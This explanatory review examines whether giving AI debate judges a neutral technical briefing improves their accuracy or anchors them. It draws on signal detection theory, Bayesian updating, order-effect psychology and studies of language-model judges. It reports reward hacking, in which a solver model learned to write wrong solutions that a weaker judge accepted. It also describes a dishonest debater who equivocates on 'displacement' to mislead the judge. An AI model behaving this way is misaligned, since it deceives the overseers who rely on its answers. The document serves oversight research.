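# Neutral briefings before AI debate and their effect on judges' accuracy

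## What a debate judge does and where a briefing would come in

Debate is a proposed method of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the answer that seems right. The judge usually starts without background on the subject. One obvious improvement would be to give the judge a neutral technical briefing first, a page explaining the terms and principles the argument depends on. The briefing might help the judge follow the debate, but it might also lead the judge to favor an answer before the debate begins. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned such a briefing to the judges of an AI debate, so any conclusion about its effect has to rest on indirect evidence from psychology, mock trials, debates with human judges and studies of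 language models as judges.

### Why people may be unable to check the work

Developers shape much of an AI system's behaviour by having people or other models rate what it produces, then training it to make highly rated behaviour more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the paper that proposed debate, starts from how this gets harder. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. There are others, such as a backflip in a simulated robot's body, that they cannot perform but can recognise when done well. On still harder tasks, even a finished and explained answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice.

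*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent has to make dozens of choices with several defensible options and follow rules that the task doesn't state, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished paper and its code directly. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the field's usual term, scalable oversight, for the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it.

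Debate adds an opponent with a reason to find the flaw. Irving and his co-authors base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say experiments must determine whether it holds in a given setting. In their example, two debaters argue about where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge did not need to know anything about passports beforehand, because the debaters raised the point when it mattered. But a judge who had decided after the second or third speech would not have heard about the expedited service, the fact that counted, so the method needs a judge who can still change their mind.

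Irving and colleagues put the argument in mathematical form by replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm and giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Such a judge can settle any problem in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify, by checking a single submitted answer. Watching a debate between perfect players lets it settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP, is thought to be far larger, and includes perfect play in many board games. The judge never has to examine the whole argument, because each speech picks out one disputed part of the last and the judge rules only on the small claim left at the end. The proof doesn't guarantee that a person can rule correctly on that claim, particularly when it contains unfamiliar words.

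### One debate, step by step

In 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran debates with human debaters at OpenAI, which they describe in *Writeup*. They wanted problems that debaters could understand thoroughly and that smart, attentive judges still got wrong. One question, which they took from the book *Thinking Physics*, was what happens to the water level in a glass when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts.

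The water level stays the same. The University of Illinois' *Floating Ice* page gives Archimedes' principle that a floating object displaces its own weight in liquid. Melting doesn't change the weight of the ice, so the meltwater exactly fills the space the cube took up below the surface. The bubble makes the cube float higher but adds almost no weight, so it makes no visible difference to the level.

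To turn this into a debate, an organiser gives one debater the answer "stays the same" and the other "rises". In the original proposal, the debaters chose their own answers and could even agree, but experimenters usually assign the answers so that one side is wrong and they can count how often the judge chooses the wrong answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), each debater made three speeches of up to 100 words. Both wrote at the same time in each round because earlier work had found that speaking second could be an advantage.

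The honest debater argues from weight. The dishonest debater argues that once the air escapes, the ice sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water level must rise. Barnes and colleagues encountered this argument in practice, and it is stronger than one might expect. It relies on two senses of "displacement". The ice alone does displace more water after the air escapes, but the ice and its air together do not, and only their combined displacement affects the water level. The dishonest debater could claim to have meant the first sense when challenged on one step and the second when challenged on the next. The honest debater had a few hundred characters to explain this to a judge who had perhaps not thought about displacement since school, and often failed.

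At the end of the debate, the judge picks an answer, sometimes with a confidence rating. When the debate is used to train the debaters, the verdict becomes their reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), for example, one copy of a Google model solves a mathematics problem, a second copy argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker model judges. The researchers sample the judge's verdict eight times, and if six of the eight votes favour the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Without the critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, which is the reward hacking in the title. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed in line with the truth for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was about two percentage points higher.

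Debates can stop once training is over because, as Irving and his co-authors point out, a trained system can simply state its answer. A judge's mistakes matter beyond the debate in which they occur, since a judge who errs in the same direction every time trains the debaters to exploit the error.

### Consultancy and the information gap

Researchers usually test whether the opponent adds anything by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge accepts or rejects it, often after asking questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the consultant argued for the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary human feedback, where a rater sees one polished answer and no objections.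 It can be an unfairly weak stand-in if the consultant has to defend an answer it would not have given. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lets the consultant argue for its own answer instead.

Both procedures assume that the debaters know, or can work out, something about the question that the judge cannot. Experimenters have to create this gap, because they need to know the right answer themselves. Irving and colleagues suggested using debaters who know more than the judge in place of debaters who think better. In their first demonstration, two programs were given a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge program, which received nothing else. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six pixels chosen by opponents in a debate. Later studies hid a text from the judge instead. In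 *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters could read a science-fiction story but the judge could not.

The ice question has a different gap, because the judge can see the whole problem and lacks only the physics. Carro et al. and Elasky et al. also hide no source text and rely on debaters more capable than their judges. A briefing's effect would depend on the gap. A summary of the hidden story would give the judge some of the withheld material, whereas a paragraph on displacement would reveal nothing hidden and would be meant to make the judge slightly more like an expert. The social-science project has both gaps, which is probably typical of the work debate is meant for.

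### What a briefing may contain

Judges already get background from the debaters, and this can mislead them. Barnes and colleagues saw dishonest debaters break the problem down in the wrong way and then make claims that were individually true but pointed to the wrong answer within that framework. An honest debater who spent the debate attacking the framework tended to do worse than one who had set it up.

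A briefing is background material that someone other than the debaters gives to the judge in order to explain the subject without favouring an answer. Competitive debating has something similar. *DebateBench* (2025), a language-model test built from tournament debates, notes that most motions come with an "Info Slide" explaining key terms. For the ice question, a briefing writer could draw on four kinds of content.

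| Content | What it might say about the ice cube | Neutral? |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and general principles | Displacement is the volume of water that an object pushes aside. A floating object displaces its own weight of water. | Yes |
| Facts of the case | The cube floats freely, and the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing. | Yes, if the selection is fair |
| Ways such arguments go wrong | Speakers may use "displacement" for the ice alone and then for the ice with its air. They may also apply rules about floating ice to ice that rests on something solid. | Only if it covers errors on both sides |
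| An opinion on the answer | Most physicists would say that the level stays the same. | No |

A neutral briefing can include facts that bear on the answer. A careful reader can get from Archimedes' principle to "stays the same" in two steps. The principle is still neutral because it would belong in a briefing on any floating-ice puzzle, including those with a different answer. For example, it also implies that the water level falls on melting if the cube contains a pebble instead of a bubble. The floating cube displaces enough water to match the pebble's weight as well as the ice's, but once the pebble sinks to the bottom of the glass, it displaces only its own volume, which is smaller.

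Facts are harder to keep neutral, because someone has to choose them. The remaining ice does settle lower once the air has escaped, but a briefing that included this fact and left out the weight of the air would give the judge half the argument for "rises". Warnings are harder still. The warning about shifting senses of "displacement" is sound, but only one side in this debate needs to shift between them, so on its own the warning rebuts that side in advance. Adding the warning about ice on solid ground restores some balance, since that mistake leads people to say "stays the same" when they should not. An expert's opinion on the answer does not meet the definition of a neutral briefing, even when the expert is right.

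A judge may also receive procedural instructions, an answer key or access to a fact-checker, each of which serves a different purpose from a briefing. Procedural instructions explain how to decide but give no information about the subject. Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, and so to accept any claim on which both agreed. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to rule on the solver's final answer and disregard the quality of the reasoning. An answer key states which side is right. Researchers withhold it from the judge, who would otherwise not need a debate, and use it to score the judge's decisions. A fact-checker answers questions as they come up, so the judge can choose what to ask based on what the debaters have said. AISI's list of open problems includes the related question of whether people who may query the strong model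 get better at telling when it is wrong. A briefing does not change with the debaters' arguments, so the judge has to guess which parts of it will matter.

### Before, after, both or neither

A briefing is meant to help the judge follow the arguments. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which comes down to a short inference about "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints". They think that a judge with basic mathematics could check the inference without knowing what the words mean, but they ask whether real people are any good at this. A glossary would make it easier. In the ice debate, a judge who already knew the difference between the two senses of "displacement" could catch the switch unaided, and the honest debater would not have to use limited words to explain the physics. A glossary would not prevent every failure. In another of the OpenAI debates,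 the honest side was fairly sure that an argument from fluid dynamics was wrong but could not find the faulty step, so even a better-informed judge would have had no identified flaw to assess.

A briefing may lead the judge to half decide before anyone speaks. Irving and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2018, asking whether a debater can change the judge's mind when the opponent opens with a falsehood the judge already believes. They had in mind beliefs that judges bring with them, but a briefing could supply a new one, and with more authority than either debater has, since it comes from a party with no stake in the result. A hurried reader might take from the page on floating bodies only that melting ice doesn't change the water level. Applying that rule without listening to the debate, the reader would get the bubble question right and the pebble question wrong. Verdicts on the bubble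 question alone would therefore not show whether the briefing had made judges better at telling which side is right or just more ready to choose one of them.

An experimenter can give the judge no briefing, a briefing before the speeches, the same briefing after them, or both. For a language model, which receives all the text before it gives a verdict, "before" and "after" are positions in the prompt rather than moments in time. A judge with no briefing depends on two interested parties for every definition. A judge who reads the briefing first can use it to understand each speech, but it may also influence how they interpret what the debaters say. A judge who reads it afterwards hears both sides without that influence, but has to go back and reinterpret arguments that may have made little sense the first time, and the briefing is then the last thing they read before the verdict.

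A briefing can affect judges' accuracy in two ways. The presence effect is the difference between having a briefing at some point and having none. The timing effect is the difference between reading the same briefing before the arguments and reading it after them. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges choose correctly 60% of the time with no briefing, 66% with one beforehand and 72% with one afterwards. The briefing helps in either position, but accuracy is six points lower when it comes first. A study that ran only the first two groups would find that the briefing helps, but would miss that it helps less when read first. A fourth group, which reads the briefing both before and after, would show whether the second reading makes up for any effect of the first, although a fair comparison has to allow for the extra time these judges spend on the material.

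## How to tell a better-informed judge from an anchored one

Judges can become more accurate after a briefing without learning anything from it. If the briefing pulls them towards one answer, and that answer is right for most of the test questions, their score goes up. Psychologists met the same problem in hearing tests, where a listener who always answers "yes, I heard it" never misses a tone. They adopted signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two situations apart from the readiness to give one of the answers.

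### Sensitivity and criterion

To apply the theory to debate, call the two answers A and B and record two rates. H is how often the judge picks A when A is right, and F is how often the judge picks A when B is right. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give these formulas:

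d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the judge can tell debates where A is right from debates where B is right. A judge who cannot tell them apart has a d′ of 0. The criterion, c, measures how strong the case for A has to look before the judge picks it, and a change in c is called a shift. The criterion is 0 for a judge with no preference and negative for one who is quick to pick A.

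The table uses invented figures for one judge without a briefing and with two different briefings.

| Judge | Picks A when A is right | Picks A when B is right | d′ | c | Accuracy if A is right in 50% of questions | Accuracy if A is right in 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 | 65% | 68% |
| Briefing that only shifts | 85% | 60% | 0.78 | −0.64 | 62.5% | 76% |
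| Briefing that teaches | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 75% | 78% |

The second briefing makes the judge pick A more often whether or not A is right, and leaves d′ unchanged. This lowers accuracy by 2.5 points on a balanced set of questions. On a set where A is usually right, it raises accuracy by eight points, to within two points of the accuracy with the informative briefing. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy on that set would mistake anchoring for better judgment. If B were right in 80% of the questions, the same shift would lower accuracy from 62% to 49%.

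Accuracy is usually a fair measure when a judge chooses between two answers, as in a debate, but according to Stanislaw and Todorov this holds only if the judge does not favour either answer in advance. A briefing may create such a preference.

Something similar has happened to language models that check other models' work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models review restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The reviewers could always see a customer review that exposed the fault. They were also shown varying accounts of how the recommending model had supposedly checked its own work. As the account grew more detailed, the reviewers' accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, but they did not get worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Their d′ was 2.42 with no account and 2.68 with the most elaborate one. They still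 caught almost every bad recommendation, but they rejected 60% of the good ones, up from 39%. An account written to defend a recommendation is not a neutral briefing, but the result shows that added text can change verdicts by shifting the criterion alone. Stanislaw and Todorov cite a finding that the definition of reasonable doubt affects jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones, and eyewitness researchers draw the same distinction.

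Sensitivity and the criterion are fully separate measures only if the judge's impressions follow normal curves of equal width in both situations. Testing this assumption requires confidence ratings as well as verdicts, so an experiment should collect both. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran 168,000 trials with three language models and found that raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, changed both sensitivity and the criterion. It might have been expected to change only the criterion. A briefing could easily change both too.

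### What an ideal judge would do

An ideal judge starts with some odds on A and multiplies them by the weight of each new piece of evidence. That weight is the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the evidence would be if A were right than if B were. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. With b for the briefing and x for the debaters' arguments, the rule is:

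ln [P(A | b, x) / P(B | b, x)] = ln [P(A) / P(B)] + ln [P(b | A) / P(b | B)] + ln [P(x | A, b) / P(x | B, b)]

The judge picks A if the total log odds for A are above zero. Suppose an undecided judge reads a briefing that favors A by 3 to 1, then hears arguments that favor B by 2 to 1. The total is 0 + 1.10 − 0.69 = 0.41, which is odds of 3 to 2, or a 60% chance that A is right.

The last term is the weight the arguments carry for a judge who has read the briefing. A glossary is useful here. A definition of "displacement" does not favour either answer to the ice-cube question, so it adds nothing to the middle term, but it lowers the weight of a speech that shifts between two senses of the word. An ideal judge who read the definition after the speech would mark the speech down by the same amount. The total is the same in either order, because the joint probability of the briefing and the arguments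 does not depend on which the judge reads first.

Real judges may not go back and reinterpret the speech once they have the definition. A person can do so only if they remember the speech well enough. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that in language models of the usual design, the internal state at each point in the prompt can draw on earlier text but not later text. If the definition comes after the speech, the model has already processed the speech without it and can combine the two only at later positions.

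Laubrock also tested the addition rule directly. Six language models judged whether German texts were written by people or by AI, and the prompt stated how common each kind was. An ideal judge's log-odds would move by exactly as much as the stated starting log-odds. The models moved less than this before post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, and most moved more afterwards. The larger movement fits the definition of anchoring, since the models gave a starting value more weight than it deserved. Debate experiments normally use post-trained models as judges.

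In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal decision-maker never expects to do worse by looking at free information before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey sketched a version in unpublished notes. Skyrms gives a short proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. Without the information, a judge has to choose the one answer that does best on average across everything it might have revealed. A judge who looks first can choose the best answer for whatever it reveals, which on average does at least as well.

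Without a briefing, a judge who thinks A has a 60% chance of being right picks A and expects to be correct 60% of the time. Suppose a briefing is equally likely to raise that chance to 80% or lower it to 40%. In the first case the judge picks A and is correct 80% of the time, and in the second the judge switches to B and is correct 60% of the time, for an average of 70%. If the briefing could move the chance only to 65% or 55%, the judge would pick A either way and still expect to be correct 60% of the time.

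The guarantee concerns what the judge expects before reading, so a true fact can still mislead in a particular case. It does not protect a judge who mistakes a slanted briefing for a fair one. Skyrms lists other assumptions, including that the judge updates correctly and then picks the answer that looks best. Getting the information must also not change what it is about. Skyrms's example is a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. In a debate, this assumption would fail if the debaters read the briefing and changed their arguments. The information must also be free, but a judge with ten minutes who spends four on a briefing has six left for the speeches. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and goes through the proof's assumptions.

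If the arguments stay the same and reading the briefing takes no time or attention from them, a briefing can lower expected accuracy only through a fault in how the judge handles it, such as trusting it too much, overlooking how its author selected the facts, or skimming the speeches because the matter already seems settled. These faults do not all affect the data in the same way. In the simple normal model, a judge who understands the speeches but gives them half the weight they deserve keeps the same sensitivity (d′), but the briefing shifts the criterion twice as far because it takes twice as much argument to outweigh it. Sensitivity falls when the judge misses or misreads what the debaters say.

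### Counting one fact twice

A judge who isn't biased towards early information can still go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a briefing contains a fact that favours A by 3 to 1, which makes an undecided judge 75% sure of A. If the debater for A then repeats the fact, the judge should stay at 75%, but a judge who counts it again reaches 9 to 1, or 90%. If the other debater then makes an argument that favours B by 5 to 1, the correct odds for A are 3 to 5, so the judge should pick B. The judge who counted the fact twice has odds of 9 to 5 and picks A.

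*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) retells Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Similarly, a debater who copies a fact from the briefing gives the judge no new reason to believe it. A debater who comes up with the same fact without seeing the briefing does give the judge some reason to believe it, but the fact is no more relevant to the answer than before. People often miss this difference. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists several human studies of what economists call correlation neglect, in which people treat agreement between overlapping sources as independent confirmation.

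Language models, at least the smaller ones, make the mistake too. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, showed four models news reports containing false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reprints from different outlets. Phi4, a somewhat larger model, went from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, went from 64% to 76%, which was not a statistically significant rise. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%, so the number of apparent sources mattered as well as the repetition. A fact that appears in both a briefing and a debater's speech also has two apparent sources. The debater would probably reword it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim when the three reports used different words.

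Warning the judge may not solve the problem. Metales and colleagues added a note that the identical reports were all reprints of one wire story. The note had no significant effect on the two small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected and accepted none of the claims, although it had accepted 64% of them when given a single report.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested newer models on problems with an exact right answer. Each model saw six reports from two sources and was told how strongly reports from the same source tended to share errors. A single report was right 65% of the time, so three agreeing reports with independent errors give odds of about 6.4 to 1, while three copies of one report give only 1.9 to 1. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the exact answer unaided. An instruction to count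 each source once made both models less accurate, because they followed it and discarded good evidence. The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 more accurate when the reports were pure copies. A debate judge told to disregard anything the briefing has already covered might lose as much accuracy as it gained, depending on the model.

### An experiment that separates presence from timing

An experiment on briefings would use finished debate transcripts so that every judge sees the same arguments. It would assign judges at random to four groups. One would get no briefing, one would read the briefing before the arguments, and one would read it after them. The fourth would read an irrelevant text of the same length, with half its members reading it before the arguments and half after. This group would show how much of any change comes from tiredness, delay or a longer prompt.

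The experimenter measures the presence effect by comparing the average of the "before" and "after" groups with the group that had no briefing. Both this and the timing effect should be calculated for accuracy, d′ and c. An ideal judge would show no timing effect on any of these measures. If real judges had a higher d′ when they read the briefing first, reading it early would have helped them follow the speeches. If d′ were the same but c had moved further towards the answer the briefing favoured, reading it early would have given them a preference without any extra understanding.

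This works only if A always stands for the answer that the briefing favours. If A were the first answer listed, and briefings leaned towards A on some questions and B on others, their effects would cancel out in c and distort d′. To find which answer a briefing favours, the experimenter can ask separate people to choose an answer after reading the question and the briefing, but not the debate. The favoured answer should be right in half of the questions. This is awkward to arrange because accurate background usually points towards the truth. One solution is to pair questions that share a briefing but have different answers, like the ice cubes with the bubble and the pebble.

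For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation for the number of judgements needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Difference to detect, on a balanced set | Independent judgements per group |
|---|---|
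| Accuracy rises from 65% to 70% | about 1,370 |
| Accuracy rises from 65% to 75% | about 330 |
| Accuracy falls from 65% to 62.5% (the pure shift above) | about 5,800 |
| Share of verdicts for A rises from 55% to 72.5% (the same shift) | about 115 |

A page of background would probably raise accuracy by less than ten points. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges reached 70.1% accuracy after a debate and 60.0% after consultancy, so adding an entire opposing debater raised accuracy by about ten points. Four groups of 1,370 come to about 5,500 judgements, while Carro and colleagues collected 507 human decisions across five experiments, with each participant judging only one debate so that one could not affect the next. A shift in verdicts towards one side is far easier to detect than a change in accuracy. A study with 115 judges per group would have a good chance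 of detecting the anchored judge in the example by counting verdicts for A, but almost no chance of doing so by measuring accuracy.

These numbers assume independent judgements, but twenty verdicts on the same question are not independent, because a confusing question tends to confuse all the judges. Shao and colleagues give a formula for dependent sources that is a usable approximation here: k judgements with correlation ρ count as k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, twenty verdicts count as about seven, and the 1,370 becomes nearly 4,000. Using every question in all four groups recovers much of the loss, because a hard question then lowers every group's score. Language-model judges can produce thousands of verdicts cheaply, but Chen and colleagues' 4,551 judgements all came from 19 restaurant tasks, so they calculated their margins of error by task. A larger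 experiment on briefings would need many more questions, each with its own debate and a briefing that someone had checked for lean.

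## How early information affects the way people weigh later arguments

Psychologists have studied how early information affects later judgements for half a century. Many studied mock jurors, doctors and auditors, who, like debate judges, have to reach a conclusion from conflicting evidence. The early information in these studies was usually a number, a one-sided argument or a piece of evidence, so applying the results to a neutral briefing takes some inference.

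### Anchoring on a number

In the best-known experiment, from a 1974 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop on a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel had stopped on 10 and 45% when it had stopped on 65. The spin gave no evidence about the right answer, so the whole difference was due to anchoring, which is when an early value or impression influences a judgment more than it should as evidence.

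Professional judges are also susceptible to anchoring. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe an experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded a prison term. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered a demand of 12 months for the same crime. The same three psychologists reported in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006) that legal experts moved their sentences towards a demand even when they had produced it themselves by throwing dice.

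The anchoring effect on numerical estimates has held up well. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 898 people. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true figure lay above or below a certain number. Estimates were about 1,570 km longer after high hints than after low hints, although the rivers in the two sets had about the same average length. In another study, people had a short time to choose between two answers about the numbers of b's and d's in a grid of letters, and the anchoring disappeared. A debate judge also chooses between two answers, but spends minutes reading arguments first, so the letter task is only a loose parallel.

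An opponent can apparently do only a little to counter an early number. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* quotes an analysis of legal cases in which defendants answered a high demand with a low counter-demand. The counter-demand had some effect but did not substantially weaken the first demand's influence.

Nobody has a secure explanation of anchoring. Röseler and colleagues report that later tests have falsified one idea, that an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. That idea would have extended easily to a briefing without numbers, since a page on floating bodies might bring to mind facts that fit one answer. Another idea is that people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too early. If so, they should stay closer to the anchor when short of time, but Röseler's team found no sign of that in any of the four studies. Without an established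 mechanism, the large effects of anchors on estimates of river lengths and on prison terms are weak grounds for expecting a page of physics to have a similar effect.

### The first word and the last word

Research on the order of arguments is closer to debate. In 1959 Norman Miller and Donald Campbell tested for primacy (extra weight given to what comes first) and recency (extra weight given to what comes last), using an edited transcript of a civil trial with each side's case gathered into one block. When people read the two blocks together and gave their opinion a week later, they tended to favour the side they had read first. When people read the blocks a week apart and gave their opinion straight after the second, they tended to favour the side they had read last. By then the first case had had a week to fade from memory. With no delay at either point, order made little difference.

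Judges of AI debates usually read everything in one sitting and decide at once, and Miller and Campbell found little effect of order under those conditions. Later studies have found recency effects even without long delays. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) gives figures from an experiment in which 315 physicians estimated the probability that a patient had an infection. Their initial estimate was 0.67. Those who saw the history and physical examination first raised their estimate to 0.78, then lowered it to 0.51 after seeing the laboratory tests. Those who saw the tests first lowered their estimate to 0.44, then raised it to 0.59 after seeing the history and examination. Each piece of evidence changed the estimate more when it came second, and the two groups' final estimates differed by 0.08 even though they had seen the same evidence.

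Burns, Pothos and White (2025), in *Dwelling on the bad*, reanalysed an experiment in which 299 people read one argument for a change in behaviour and one against it, then rated how likely the average American was to make the change. The later argument influenced the final rating more, especially when people also had to give a rating after the first argument, because stating an opinion then reduced the first argument's effect on the final rating. Arguments against the change also had a more lasting effect than arguments for it. If the same is true of debate, a briefing's warning about a type of bad argument might influence the judge for longer than its neutral explanations.

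Other studies have found a primacy effect, in which earlier information has more influence. According to *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, a mathematical study of persuasion, researchers have largely established that order matters, but they have not established which position has the advantage.

### The belief-adjustment model

In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a model meant to predict when each effect would appear. A person who revises an opinion after every item follows this rule:

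S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k × [s(x_k) − R]

S_k is the strength of belief after item k, on a scale from 0 to 1, and s(x_k) is the strength of the item, positive if it supports the belief and negative if it counts against it. The reference point, R, is 0 when people treat each item as evidence for or against the belief, as a debate judge would. When they treat each item as an estimate of where the answer lies, R is their current belief, and the rule becomes a kind of averaging.

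Recency comes from the weight, w_k, which in its simplest form equals the prior belief, S_(k−1), for an item against the belief and 1 − S_(k−1) for an item in favour. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) write in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* that negative information lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and positive information raises it less.

Suppose one debater argues for answer A and another for answer B, each with a strength of 0.4. The table compares an undecided judge with a judge whose briefing left them 70% sure of A.

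| Judge and order of speeches | Start | After first speech | After second speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided, A's debater first | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Undecided, B's debater first | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Briefed, A's debater first | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.492 |
| Briefed, B's debater first | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.652 |

The briefing put the second judge 0.20 ahead of the first. After two speeches, the lead is 0.072 in either order, because each speech removes 40% of the remaining gap. After six speeches, three from each side, it would be 0.009. The order of the speeches matters more, making a difference of 0.16, the square of the speeches' strength, whatever the starting point. The last speaker wins in all four rows.

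An ideal judge with good reason to be 70% sure of A would still be 70% sure after hearing two equally strong opposing arguments, because the arguments should cancel. The step-by-step judge, by contrast, loses most of the information from the briefing. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* similarly shows that people who give too little weight to their existing beliefs should be biased towards recent evidence. Losing an initial lean is therefore desirable only if the lean was unjustified.

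People who give a single answer at the end can follow a different rule:

S_k = S_0 + w_k × [s(x_1, …, x_k) − R]

They combine all the items into one impression and adjust their starting belief, S_0, once. Equal and opposite speeches then cancel, and the briefed judge stays at 0.70. The recency effect should disappear, though a primacy effect can appear if they take the first item as their starting point.

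Debate judges usually answer only at the end, but they may still revise their view step by step as they read. Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to do this when the material was long or complex. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting* (Pietsch and Messier, 2017) describes a test in which people read mixed evidence on whether a company could stay in business and gave one judgement at the end. Business students, who were unfamiliar with the task, showed a recency effect, but auditors, who knew the task, did not. A judge who is new to physics and reading a dispute about displacement is probably more like the students.

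Pietsch and Messier's review concludes that accounting research generally confirms the model's main prediction for conflicting evidence, which is recency. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports that recency effects were larger when the conflicting items differed more in strength, as the model implies, and that the effects persisted despite training intended to help people understand the task. However, Burns and colleagues note that one competing model, which uses mathematics from quantum theory, has fitted data from doctors and mock jurors better.

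Hogarth and Einhorn thought that people would respond less and less to each new item in a long series, which would favour primacy in a long debate. If each speech had half the effective strength of the one before, starting from 0.4, the briefed judge's lead after six speeches would be 0.079, instead of the 0.009 that would remain if the strength stayed at 0.4.

### When the early favourite changes how people read the evidence

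Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo's work on jurors suggests that the strength of a speech depends on who hears it, whereas the belief-adjustment example treats it as the same for every listener. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* describes their first experiment, in which 126 students received a packet of background facts, opening arguments and witness affidavits from a mock civil case, and another 122 received similar material. A second study used prospective jurors. Both students and prospective jurors distorted new evidence in favour of whichever side they currently thought was ahead, according to Newswise's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001). This is called predecisional distortion because it happens before the juror has reached a decision.

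Dan Simon and his colleagues found that an emerging verdict also changes how people view evidence they have already seen. Carbone (2015) describes the procedure in *It Must Have Been Him*. Participants first rated pieces of evidence in unconnected stories, such as how likely an eyewitness was to have identified the right person. They then read about a trial containing the same kinds of evidence with names and details added, said which verdict they leaned toward, rated the evidence again, and reached a verdict. At the start, a participant's rating of the eyewitness had little to do with their rating of the fingerprints. By the end, the ratings had shifted to fit the verdict. People who acquitted had come to trust the evidence for innocence more and the evidence for guilt less, and people who convicted had shifted the other way. The case was close and split participants about equally, yet nearly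 all of them reported the highest or second-highest level of confidence.

Carbone repeated the experiment with 306 mock jurors and improved it by randomising the order of the evidence and which side each item supported. The shifts appeared again, and an early leaning towards guilt or innocence biased how jurors interpreted ambiguous evidence afterwards. The jurors did not realise how far their views of the evidence had moved. Asking them to justify their decisions or to play devil's advocate with each item did not help. In the accounting test, however, having to justify a judgement reduced the recency effect, so a method that reduces one bias may not reduce the other.

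Carbone found no such shifts among practising public defenders, which suggests they may not be universal, though defenders differ from jurors in motive as well as training. In a third study, jurors read the defence case either immediately after the prosecution's or after a delay. Among jurors who acquitted, the shifts were slightly smaller without the delay, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

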